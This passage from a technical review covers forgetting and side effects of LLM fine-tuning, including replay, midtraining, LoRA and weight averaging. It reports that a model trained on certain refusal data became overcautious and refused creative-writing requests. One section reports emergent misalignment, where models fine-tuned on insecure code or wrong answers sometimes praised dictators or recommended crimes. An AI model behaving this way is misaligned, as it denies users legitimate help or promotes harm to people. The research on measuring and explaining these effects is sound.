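Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of known and unknown facts within each type also matters. They trained models on invented biographies and varied the share of unknown facts of one type, such as university subjects. A small number of unknown facts did far more harm when the training set contained no known facts of that type. The models also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. This fits with blind guessing, because a name doesn't help a model predict an answer it has never learned.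 Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of the attention to names and much of the accuracy.

The best evidence for a habit in realistic data comes from *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split the answers in a crowd-written instruction set into separate claims, then checked whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall each one. It recalled about 79 per cent of the claims that required knowledge. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only which of these claims each set kept. The table shows the results when the resulting models wrote biographies of 500 people.

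| Known share of the claims | Refusals | Supported share of claims made | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The same 302 refusals taught the model to decline often, but only when the other answers in the training data stayed within its knowledge, much as in Kang's experiment with random labels. Its accuracy rose, but it made fewer correct statements. A model trained on a similar set was also too cautious, refusing 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

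### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming.

The model fine-tuned by Betley's team gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance (Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The team chose the eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is therefore a better estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general.

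Training on a control set of secure code did not produce the broad misbehaviour. In a second control set, the prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone did not cause it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also found misalignment after training on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause it. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so ordinary mistakes did not qualify.

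### The persona explanation

Wang's team suggest that pretraining gives a model many personas, or patterns of how different characters write, because web text contains villains and satirists as well as experts. Strengthening one bad persona lowers the loss on every bad training answer, and that persona then influences replies on other subjects.

Suppose a malicious writer would produce a certain piece of insecure code with probability 0.5, and a careful writer with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the malicious writer would answer an unrelated question harmfully 20 per cent of the time, and the careful writer never would.

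| | Weight on the malicious writer | Probability of the insecure code | Loss | Harmful answer to the unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.6% | 5.12 | 0.2% |
| After training | 90% | 45% | 0.80 | 18% |

This is the mixture used earlier for hidden abilities, with writers in place of tasks. The mixture also explains the result of the security-course control, because a careful writer would supply insecure code for a course too, so giving the malicious writer more weight hardly lowers the loss.

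Wang and colleagues found internal features that became more active in the misaligned models. The most influential feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to pretraining documents about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

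Nadaf extended the test by identifying a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activity before any harmful fine-tuning, then blocking them throughout training. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. However, the blocked model did not learn the narrow behaviour either, so the experiment doesn't show that a persona causes training on one subject to change answers on another. In a separate test, Nadaf did not reproduce the result of the security-course control. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

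Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuning does not change a model's persona wholesale. They measured how far the base model's representation of each test prompt was from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, prompts further from the training data tended to produce less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models simply told to act as an evil character showed no such pattern. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. In three of the four data sets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may account for part of the correlation.

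These findings rule out a simple switch that affects every answer equally. The best reading of the current evidence seems to be that training strengthens an existing disposition, most of all on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the argument from the loss. It tested different learning schedules on one narrow data set and found none that clearly produced better behavior at a similar or lower training loss. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) still describes the cause as contested, because each explanation rests on different models, data and tests.

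### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only 2 showed it in both training runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters, and 3 others showed it in one run. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, so general damage from fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference. Where the effect occurred, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before it appeared. As with unknown facts, stopping training early avoided most of the harm. Early stopping worked less well for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models worse early in training, though that advice is also much closer to the test questions about safety and harm.

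The size of the effect can depend on superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in answer length largely explained the apparent correction. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again. Wang's team had also reported a rapid correction, with misaligned answers falling to 0.1 per cent after 35 small training steps on secure code. These results show that good behaviour is easy to restore, but they do not show that the underlying tendency to misbehave has gone.

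### Forgetting and ordinary instruction data

A model with emergent misalignment has gained a tendency that its training rewarded, rather than only forgotten something. Training on good answers to the same prompts helps to distinguish the two, because it should do similar damage if training on the subject simply disrupts the model's earlier behaviour. Domingues and colleagues tested this with eight open models and 13 harmful data sets, 12 of which had a matching set with good answers. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data and checked for a loss of general ability. The models trained on good answers showed almost no emergent misalignment.

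Ordinary instruction sets are much more like these controls than like the harmful sets. When Wang's team mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared only if at least a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code answers were bad. The team also saw mild misalignment after training on harmless human-written data, but only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned before the training. A developer who has removed most of the bad answers therefore has little reason to expect broad misbehaviour of this kind, although fine-tuning may still weaken the effects of other safety training.

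Unknown facts are harder to avoid, since even a carefully written answer may contain something the base model never learned. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below the base model's and 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of their runs. A judge still preferred the tuned model's replies more often.

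## Mixing pretraining data with fine-tuning data

Narrow fine-tuning data contain few examples that would correct damage to a model's other abilities. Developers can supply such examples by mixing pretraining and fine-tuning data at different points in training. Replay adds pretraining text to the fine-tuning data. Midtraining adds specialised text to the later part of pretraining, and early exposure puts the fine-tuning data themselves into pretraining.

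### Replay during fine-tuning

With replay, each training example comes from the pretraining data with probability p and from the fine-tuning data otherwise. The average loss is then

(1 − p) L_ft + p L_pre

so an update that helps with the demonstrations but harms the prediction of web text now has a cost. The pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective does the same job in reinforcement learning.

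A small p can be enough when some solution suits both kinds of data. In the earlier example with two weights, training on the new task alone (a + b = 1) stopped at a = b = 0.5, although the old task needed a = 0. If the old task's loss is a² and has a weighting of 1 per cent, the best solution is a = 0 and b = 1, which satisfies both tasks completely. Gradient descent approaches this solution slowly, though. With a step size of 0.1, it quickly gets near a = 0.5 and then needs about 700 steps to halve a.

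To measure how much replay language models need, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including GitHub code, emails and Wikipedia. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replay share from 0 to 5 per cent, which made 1,500 runs in all. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen fine-tuning text. The pretraining loss of these checkpoints closely followed the formula

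L_after = L_before + A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the replay share as a fraction, so 1 per cent is 0.01. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. For GitHub code, A = 85, B = 1,512, α = 0.61, β = 0.33 and E = 0.05.

Take a model with 109 million parameters and 3 million tokens of code. Without replay, the middle term is

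85 × 3,000,000^0.33 / 109,000,000^0.61 ≈ 85 × 137 / 80,000 ≈ 0.146

Adding E gives a predicted rise of 0.196 nats in the pretraining loss. With 1 per cent replay, 1 + Bp is 16.1, and 16.1^0.61 is about 5.45. The middle term shrinks to 0.027 and the predicted rise to 0.077. The same calculation for two other kinds of text gives quite different benefits:

| Fine-tuning text | Predicted rise, no replay | Predicted rise, 1% replay |
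|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics questions | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| GitHub code | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Replay helps most where fine-tuning does most damage, which in these experiments tended to be on text unlike the pretraining data.

In the formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For GitHub code, 1 per cent replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the number of parameters by 16. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a fraction p of the parameters is still used for the pretraining task, and is B times more efficient at it because its features already suit that task. This is their interpretation of a fitted curve, and they didn't test it inside the network.

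In this formula, forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data, D, because D is in the numerator. The model takes longer to overfit a larger dataset, so the best checkpoint comes later, when the model has changed more from its starting point.

### What 1 per cent replay protects

By the paper's own formula, mixing in 1 per cent of pretraining data reduces forgetting but does not prevent it, as the paper's main practical conclusion claims. In the GitHub example, replay removes about four-fifths of the middle term but leaves E unchanged, and even 5 per cent replay would leave a rise of 0.06. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a constant thirtieth of the peak pretraining rate, whereas pretraining had ended at a hundredth of the peak. Further training at the higher rate undoes some of the benefit of that final decay, even if all the text comes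 from the pretraining set. A lower fine-tuning rate might therefore reduce E, the part of forgetting that replay doesn't affect.

The formula's predictions were off by an average of 0.49 per cent of the whole pretraining loss, or about 0.015 nats if the loss is 3. That is small compared with the reduction of 0.12 from replay in the GitHub example, but it matters for smaller differences, such as the one between 1 and 5 per cent replay. When the researchers fitted the constants using only the three smallest models and at most 3 million tokens, the error on the larger models and data sets rose only to 0.83 per cent.

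A bigger limitation is that all 12 kinds of fine-tuning data were plain text for the model to continue. None of the experiments used a chat template, answers to instructions or preference data. The 1 per cent figure is a reasonable starting point for adapting a model to a new subject, but it isn't an established rule for training an assistant.

Average pretraining loss is also a poor guide to rare abilities. In one run, the model reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps, when 1 per cent replay had supplied about 600,000 tokens, or fewer than 600 passages. A sample this small can counteract a general shift that affects all web text, but it is unlikely to mention any particular obscure fact, and losing a few such facts would hardly change the average loss. In the earlier web-text experiments with Llama-2, some models' loss looked normal even though they had not regained some knowledge.

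The replay passages also need to be varied. Bethune and colleagues restricted their smallest model to between 32,000 and 3.2 million distinct replay tokens. Even a small set was enough when there was little fine-tuning data. With a lot of fine-tuning data, the model saw the same replay passages many times and overfitted to them, which raised its loss on other web text.

### Replay can improve the new task

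In Bethune's experiments, up to 5 per cent replay had little effect on the fine-tuning loss, even though it takes training steps away from the new task. Replay sometimes lowered the loss slightly when fine-tuning text was scarce. Kotha and Liang found larger gains with much more replay.

The researchers trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens in total, using C4 as the general text. The target data were 4 million tokens of mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instructions (Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions), which the models could see many times. In the runs that used replay, it made up between 25 and 87.5 per cent of the final stage. They shortened pretraining to compensate, so replay didn't increase the total number of training steps.

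They express the gains as data efficiency. They trained a reference recipe on 4 to 64 million target tokens and fitted a curve to its loss, L(D) = aD^b + c. For any other recipe, they used the curve to find how many target tokens the reference would need to match its loss. Suppose the reference would need 5 million tokens to match ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5 million to match fine-tuning with replay. Replay then improves data efficiency by a factor of 1.5, so ordinary fine-tuning would need about 1.5 times as much target data to do as well.

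| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Midtraining with replay and earlier target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Flan) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code (StarCoder) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The first column compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning. The other two compare it with midtraining that puts all the target data at the end, without replay. One caption in the paper lists both 1.87 and 2.06 as figures for mathematics, but the main text gives them as figures for Flan. A later calculation in the paper confirms that the midtraining figure is for Flan.

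These factors exaggerate the differences between subjects, because where the loss falls slowly with more data, a small improvement corresponds to many extra tokens. Kotha and Liang note that in fine-tuning, the loss improved by fairly similar amounts for the three kinds of data.

The midtraining baseline used a single learning-rate schedule, with a sharp decay only in the last tenth of training, and kept the optimiser's running averages instead of resetting them before the target data. These changes alone improved data efficiency over ordinary fine-tuning by a factor of 2.77 for instructions, 6.37 for mathematics and 9.92 for code, all larger than the gain from adding replay to fine-tuning. The researchers therefore ask developers to release checkpoints from before the final decay, together with the optimiser state. Their request fits the evidence that a low final learning rate makes a base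 model more fragile.

Kotha and Liang offer two possible explanations for why unrelated text helps. The first is that the training loss rises sharply when fine-tuning begins, and replaying pretraining data may soften that rise or give the model more steps to recover. The second is that replay may reduce overfitting, which they illustrate using a linear model with 400 weights. When there are fewer fine-tuning points than weights, the model fits the noise and can do worse than random guessing, but mixing in some pretraining points greatly reduces the error.

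In the linear model, penalizing the size of the adjustment worked even better than replay. Weight decay helped language models very little, but it isn't quite comparable because it pulls weights towards zero, whereas the penalty pulls the linear model towards its pretrained solution. So replay may be useful partly because it keeps the model near its starting point, and the experiments don't establish that web text is the best way to do that.

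They also fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version learned to navigate websites from recorded demonstrations, and its accuracy without replay was 32.9 per cent. Adding general instruction data raised this by up to 4.5 points, more than demonstrations from a different web-navigation dataset did. The base version learned Basque from 200 million tokens, and replaying general web text raised its accuracy on Basque common-sense questions by up to 2 points. Both gains are for the best share of replayed data tried, so a developer who fixed the share in advance should expect somewhat less.

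For web navigation, the replay data were instructions rather than web text because the model had most recently been trained on instructions. Replaying web pages to an assistant may preserve its ability to predict web pages but not its behavior as an assistant.

Replay was also less useful when the model had already been trained on some of the target data. When three-quarters of the code was moved into the first stage of training, replay in the second stage no longer lowered the loss on code and sometimes raised it.

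### Midtraining

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of introducing specialised text before fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens. In some runs, they replaced part of the C4 text with specialised text from a certain point onwards. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way. For each fine-tuning set, the table compares pretraining on C4 alone with the mixture that gave the largest model its lowest loss on that set. Two mixtures tied for the lowest loss on SciQ, and the table shows one of them.

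| Fine-tuning set | Best mixture | Loss on that set | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 20% code | 2.174 → 1.888 | 3.075 → 3.070 |
| GSM8K | 12% mathematics | 0.942 → 0.851 | 3.134 → 3.018 |
| SciQ | 5% Flan instructions | 1.858 → 1.856 | 3.201 → 3.192 |
| LIMA | 12% mathematics | 3.316 → 3.310 | 2.900 → 2.893 |

The fall of 0.286 nats in Python loss means the model gave the correct tokens a probability about a third higher on average. Mathematics also improved, and the model forgot less of its web text after fine-tuning. The earlier gradient bound suggests this should happen, because a model that already predicts the demonstrations well has less to change.

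Midtraining barely helped the billion-parameter model on LIMA, the only general instruction set among the four. The best mixture lowered the loss by 0.006, and midtraining on Flan instructions made no measurable difference. Smaller models sometimes gained more. For example, a set of general knowledge and dialogue lowered the 160-million-parameter model's loss on LIMA by 0.092. But the billion-parameter result gives little reason to think that this kind of midtraining makes learning to be an assistant much easier.

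This is not a strong test of instruction midtraining in general, because Flan made up only 5 per cent of the mixture and its tasks, many of them with short answers, are quite unlike LIMA's long, open-ended replies. Kotha and Liang's large gains for instructions came from models trained and tested on Flan itself. Together, the two studies suggest that how closely the early data match the later data matters more than whether both are instruction data.

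Liu and colleagues measured this match with their word-count proximity score. They subtracted C4's proximity to a fine-tuning set from the mixture's proximity to it, which gives 0.16 for the code mixture and Python. This difference correlated with the improvement in loss at 0.87 in the 70-million-parameter model and less strongly in larger models. They tested only 20 pairs of mixtures and fine-tuning sets, and many had a difference near zero. Much of the correlation probably comes from a few obvious matches, such as code with code, so the score may be less useful for choosing between two plausible mixtures.

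Keeping general text in the mixture seems to help too. The researchers compared 20 per cent code from early in pretraining with a switch to nothing but code after 83 billion tokens. These are the results for the 160-million-parameter model after fine-tuning on Python:

| Pretraining | Approximate code tokens | Loss on Python | Loss on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 2.134 | 5.079 |
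| 100% code from 83 billion tokens | 45 billion | 2.219 | 5.369 |

The model with the mixture trained on about half as much code but did better on both measures. However, its training also included code much earlier, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of mixing from that of starting early.

Another experiment varied both the share of code and when it was added. When code was added early in pretraining, a mixture with 80 per cent code gave the lowest loss on Python. When it was added after 105 billion tokens, 80 per cent was much worse than 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of plasticity, meaning the model becomes less able to adapt as training goes on. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by then. A low rate would explain why late code helped less, but not why a larger share of it was worse than a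 smaller one.

The best-performing code mixture began after only a tenth of pretraining. This is far earlier than what developers of models such as Olmo 3 call midtraining, a short, separate stage, so midtraining may not produce gains of the same size.

### Early exposure

An ability learned in post-training can itself be lost when someone fine-tunes the model again. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the way a model first learns an ability affects how well it keeps it. They trained models in three stages:

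1. Pretraining on C4, with or without some of the post-training data mixed in.
2. Post-training on text about music (MusicPile) or on Flan instructions.
3. Fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry texts (ChemPile).

The main experiments trained a model with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion pretraining tokens and up to 300 million post-training tokens. Pretraining included the post-training data at most once, so that data made up at most about 3 per cent of the pretraining text.

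In one experiment, the researchers continued post-training on music until the model stopped improving. The loss on music was then nearly the same regardless of how much music the model had seen in pretraining. But after the chemistry stage, models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models only right after post-training would have missed this benefit. Feng and colleagues cite other work in which early mixing also improved performance immediately after fine-tuning.

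Those models had seen more music in total, which alone could explain their better retention. A second experiment therefore split a single pass through the music data between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining raised the loss on music immediately after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry stage. The paper concludes that the best split is between the extremes. But it also reports that retention kept improving as the share in pretraining rose, so an intermediate split is probably best only for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the later fine-tuning.

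Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. In a simplified version, the network has a feature used only for music, whose strength is the product of two weights, u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If both are zero when post-training begins, neither can change, however useful the feature would be. The network then has to learn music by altering features that it also uses for general text, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes. A little music in pretraining lets the music-only feature develop while the network is still forming its features. Chemistry text doesn't activate this feature, so later training on chemistry leaves it unchanged.

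Real networks don't have features that are exactly zero or used for only one subject. Unlike a simple count of training examples, the theory still gives a reason why 3 per cent of the pretraining text could have an effect two stages later.

In larger models, the benefit of early exposure varied with the post-training data. At one billion parameters, early exposure to music again improved the trade-off between learning the last task and remembering the post-training data. With Flan as the post-training data, early exposure made no noticeable difference to that trade-off, though it did help preserve the ability to predict C4. With Tülu 3's broader instruction data, it improved the trade-off again. These experiments used only SFT as the last stage, not preference training or reinforcement learning.

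They also looked for the same pattern in the public base and SFT models of OLMo 2 7B. They trained the SFT model on chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3. The loss rose less on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Even among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well before the chemistry training, the loss rose only about a quarter as much on those familiar to the base model as on the others. This comparison can't show that early exposure caused the difference, because familiar examples may also be simpler or more conventional. It does suggest that examples a model predicts equally well after SFT can differ greatly in how well that performance survives further training.

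Mixing in 1 per cent general text during post-training further improved retention in the small models. At one billion parameters, mixing in 1 or 10 per cent made little difference to how well the models retained the post-training data, but it still helped preserve general text prediction. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped models of both sizes retain the post-training data, but it also raised the loss on C4 in many of the one-billion-parameter runs.

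### When the pretraining data are not available

Most people who fine-tune an open model can't replay its pretraining data because the developer hasn't released it. The simplest substitute is a proxy corpus. Kotha and Liang used SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, in place of Llama's pretraining data, and two public instruction sets, OpenHermes and UltraChat, in place of its post-training data. Performance on the new tasks improved, which shows that the match need not be exact, but these runs didn't measure how well a proxy protects old abilities. A proxy can also introduce its own shift. A mostly English corpus, for instance, will do little to protect a multilingual model's Korean.

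Developers can also sample rehearsal text from the base model before fine-tuning and mix it into the training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* used self-generated examples to preserve a small network's earlier skills. The loss on such samples is a cross-entropy with the base model as its target, so minimising it also minimises forward KL from the base model. The expected gradient from this text is zero at the start of fine-tuning, and it pulls the model back towards the base model only once the two differ.

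Real pretraining text can correct the model's mistakes, whereas self-generated text can at best keep the model as it was, errors included. Self-generated samples can also miss rare abilities. If an ability appears in one sampled text out of 100,000, a rehearsal set of 1,000 texts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A developer can prompt the model for rare abilities, but must first decide which ones to protect. For an instruction-tuned model, the samples should also include answers to realistic requests, since most of its users depend on those rather than on its predictions of web pages.

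### The cost in compute

If a developer keeps the number of fine-tuning steps on the new data fixed, a replay share of p multiplies the total number of steps by 1/(1 − p). One per cent replay adds about 1 per cent to the total, while 50 per cent doubles it and 75 per cent quadruples it. Even the larger shares are often practical for a short fine-tuning run. They are harder to justify in a long post-training run, where testing different mixtures would also take more compute.

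Midtraining and early exposure don't have to add training steps if the specialised text replaces general text. Their main drawback is that developers have to choose the specialised text before or during pretraining, and testing a different choice from the start requires another pretraining run. A company that wants to adapt an open model to its own records usually can't redo the pretraining, so replay is the practical option. The open model's developer can mix in kinds of data that many users are likely to need later, but repeating a small set too often can cause overfitting in pretraining as well.

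## Limiting the change to the weights

A developer with no suitable text to replay can instead limit how much fine-tuning changes the weights. They can do this during training, by training fewer parameters or penalizing changes to the weights, or afterwards, by averaging the old and new weights.

### Low-rank adaptation

The most popular restriction is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

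W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million weights in W. At rank 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

In LoRA at rank 16, matrix A reduces each input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and matrix B turns those 16 into a change in the layer's output. If all 16 are zero, the output stays the same. But LoRA doesn't limit the size of the change for other inputs, and the 16 directions can overlap with those that older abilities depend on.

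Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three tests of common sense and science. After SFT on code, this average was 41.4 per cent with full fine-tuning and 50.9 per cent with LoRA at rank 64. The rank-64 model also learned less. It solved 41.7 per cent of HumanEval's Python problems after four passes through the training data, while full fine-tuning reached a best score of 49.7 per cent. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. Neither weight decay nor dropout achieved this.

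The results for mathematics were less favourable to LoRA. After 16 passes, LoRA at rank 256 averaged 56.7 per cent on the three tests and full fine-tuning averaged 55.9 per cent, but full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

### When LoRA learns as much

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the layers, especially the MLPs, and had enough capacity for the data. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times as high as for full fine-tuning.

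In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines estimate that a policy-gradient method learns about one bit from each sampled answer, since each answer receives a single reward. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters. These experiments didn't measure forgetting. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, in a highly simplified setting, KL drift has an upper limit that grows with the rank. In its short runs with models of one to three billion parameters, LoRA preserved reasoning performance without a KL penalty.

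### When LoRA forgets more

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on RoBERTa, a small language model, at equal accuracy on the new task. LoRA generally caused less forgetting, so its advantage didn't come only from learning less. At high learning rates, however, it caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

They traced the damage to intruder dimensions. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions, called its singular vectors. LoRA often added strong new directions, the intruders, that resembled none of the original ones, whereas full fine-tuning almost never did. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength, which removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening original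 directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

Intruders can also accumulate. When Shuttleworth's team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence and merged each LoRA update into the weights, the model lost earlier abilities faster than with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, another small model. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5 against 59.5 per cent, so it must have learned the earlier tasks much better initially, and the LoRA model had less accuracy to lose.

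The learning rate may explain much of LoRA's reputation for forgetting less. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and included checkpoints from partway through training. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, as long as fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. When they kept only the learning rate that worked best on the new task, they reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result that LoRA learns less and forgets less, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate does the same.

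Their experiment with Llama-2-7B covered only mathematics, where Biderman's team had already found that full fine-tuning did slightly better. It is still unclear whether LoRA keeps its advantage on code in a model of that size when both methods are tried with a full range of learning rates. LoRA needs less memory, which is a good reason to use it either way.

### Penalising changes to important weights

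Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, lets every weight change but charges more for changes to those that matter to old tasks:

loss = L_ft + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the original value of weight i, and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight on old data. For small changes, forward KL on the old data is approximately ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼ, where Δᵢ is the change in weight i and the sum covers all pairs of weights. EWC keeps only the terms where i = j, so it approximates a penalty on drift.

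Leaving out the other terms can matter. Suppose a model's output depends only on the difference between two weights, and F is 1 for each. Raising both by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 produces a KL of about 0.02. If λ is 1, the EWC penalty is 0.01 in both cases.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a related penalty to the LoRA adapters alone. The penalty reduced the loss of earlier abilities by roughly four percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further, but the model learned the new task more slowly or less well. Estimating the importance of weights from a broader collection of data also protected earlier abilities better. Such penalties therefore still require old data, or a substitute, to estimate importance, even though the model never trains on that data again.

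### Averaging the weights

Averaging requires no change to training. If θ₀ holds the weights before a stage of training and θ₁ the weights after it, the averaged model is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose that the loss on old tasks rises with the square of the distance from θ₀, and the loss on the new task with the square of the distance from θ₁. The model halfway between them then has a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the improvement. This favourable exchange depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is high between the two sets of weights, the average can be worse than either model.

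Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested weight averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They instruction-tuned the model, then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness by generating several answers to each prompt and training it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

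Lin, Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to the weights, and a penalty on changes to the model's outputs. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all of them. In a separate comparison, it also beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when there was four times as much replay data as preference-training data. They suggest that replay did poorly because the replay data still covered only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text.

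The best α differed between layers. Averaging the lower layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, perhaps because all the tasks use similar basic representations of words. The researchers therefore divided the network into several parts and chose a separate α for each, which improved the trade-off further.

Harmon and colleagues got much worse results when they tried merging on newer models. Mixing even a small share of the original weights into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or the reasoning model OpenThinker3-7B hurt performance, severely for OpenThinker3. The earlier OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly before merging. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't reliably reduce forgetting in current post-training.

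One likely reason for the disagreement is how far training had moved the models. OpenLLaMA had been through a preference stage, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder had trained on a large code corpus and OpenThinker3 on a large set of long reasoning. Harmon's team suspect that their checkpoints were further apart than is usual in merging research, which would make the simple picture of two smooth curves less reliable. They also note that they merged only two checkpoints, while earlier work often merged eight or more. A reasoning model may be especially fragile because it has to finish a long chain of working before answering, and averaging two styles of answering might produce a model that does neither properly.

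The studies also measured success differently. Lin, Lin and colleagues looked for the best trade-off between reward and old abilities, so a merged model could lose some reward and still count as a success. Harmon mainly compared the merged model with the fully post-trained one. If post-training taught the model to answer a question and merging undid this, that counted as forgetting, even though the original model also got it wrong. But this can't explain the whole result. If merging had restored many lost abilities, the comparison would also have shown large gains, and for Qwen2.5-Coder the gains were small.

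### Keeping the original model

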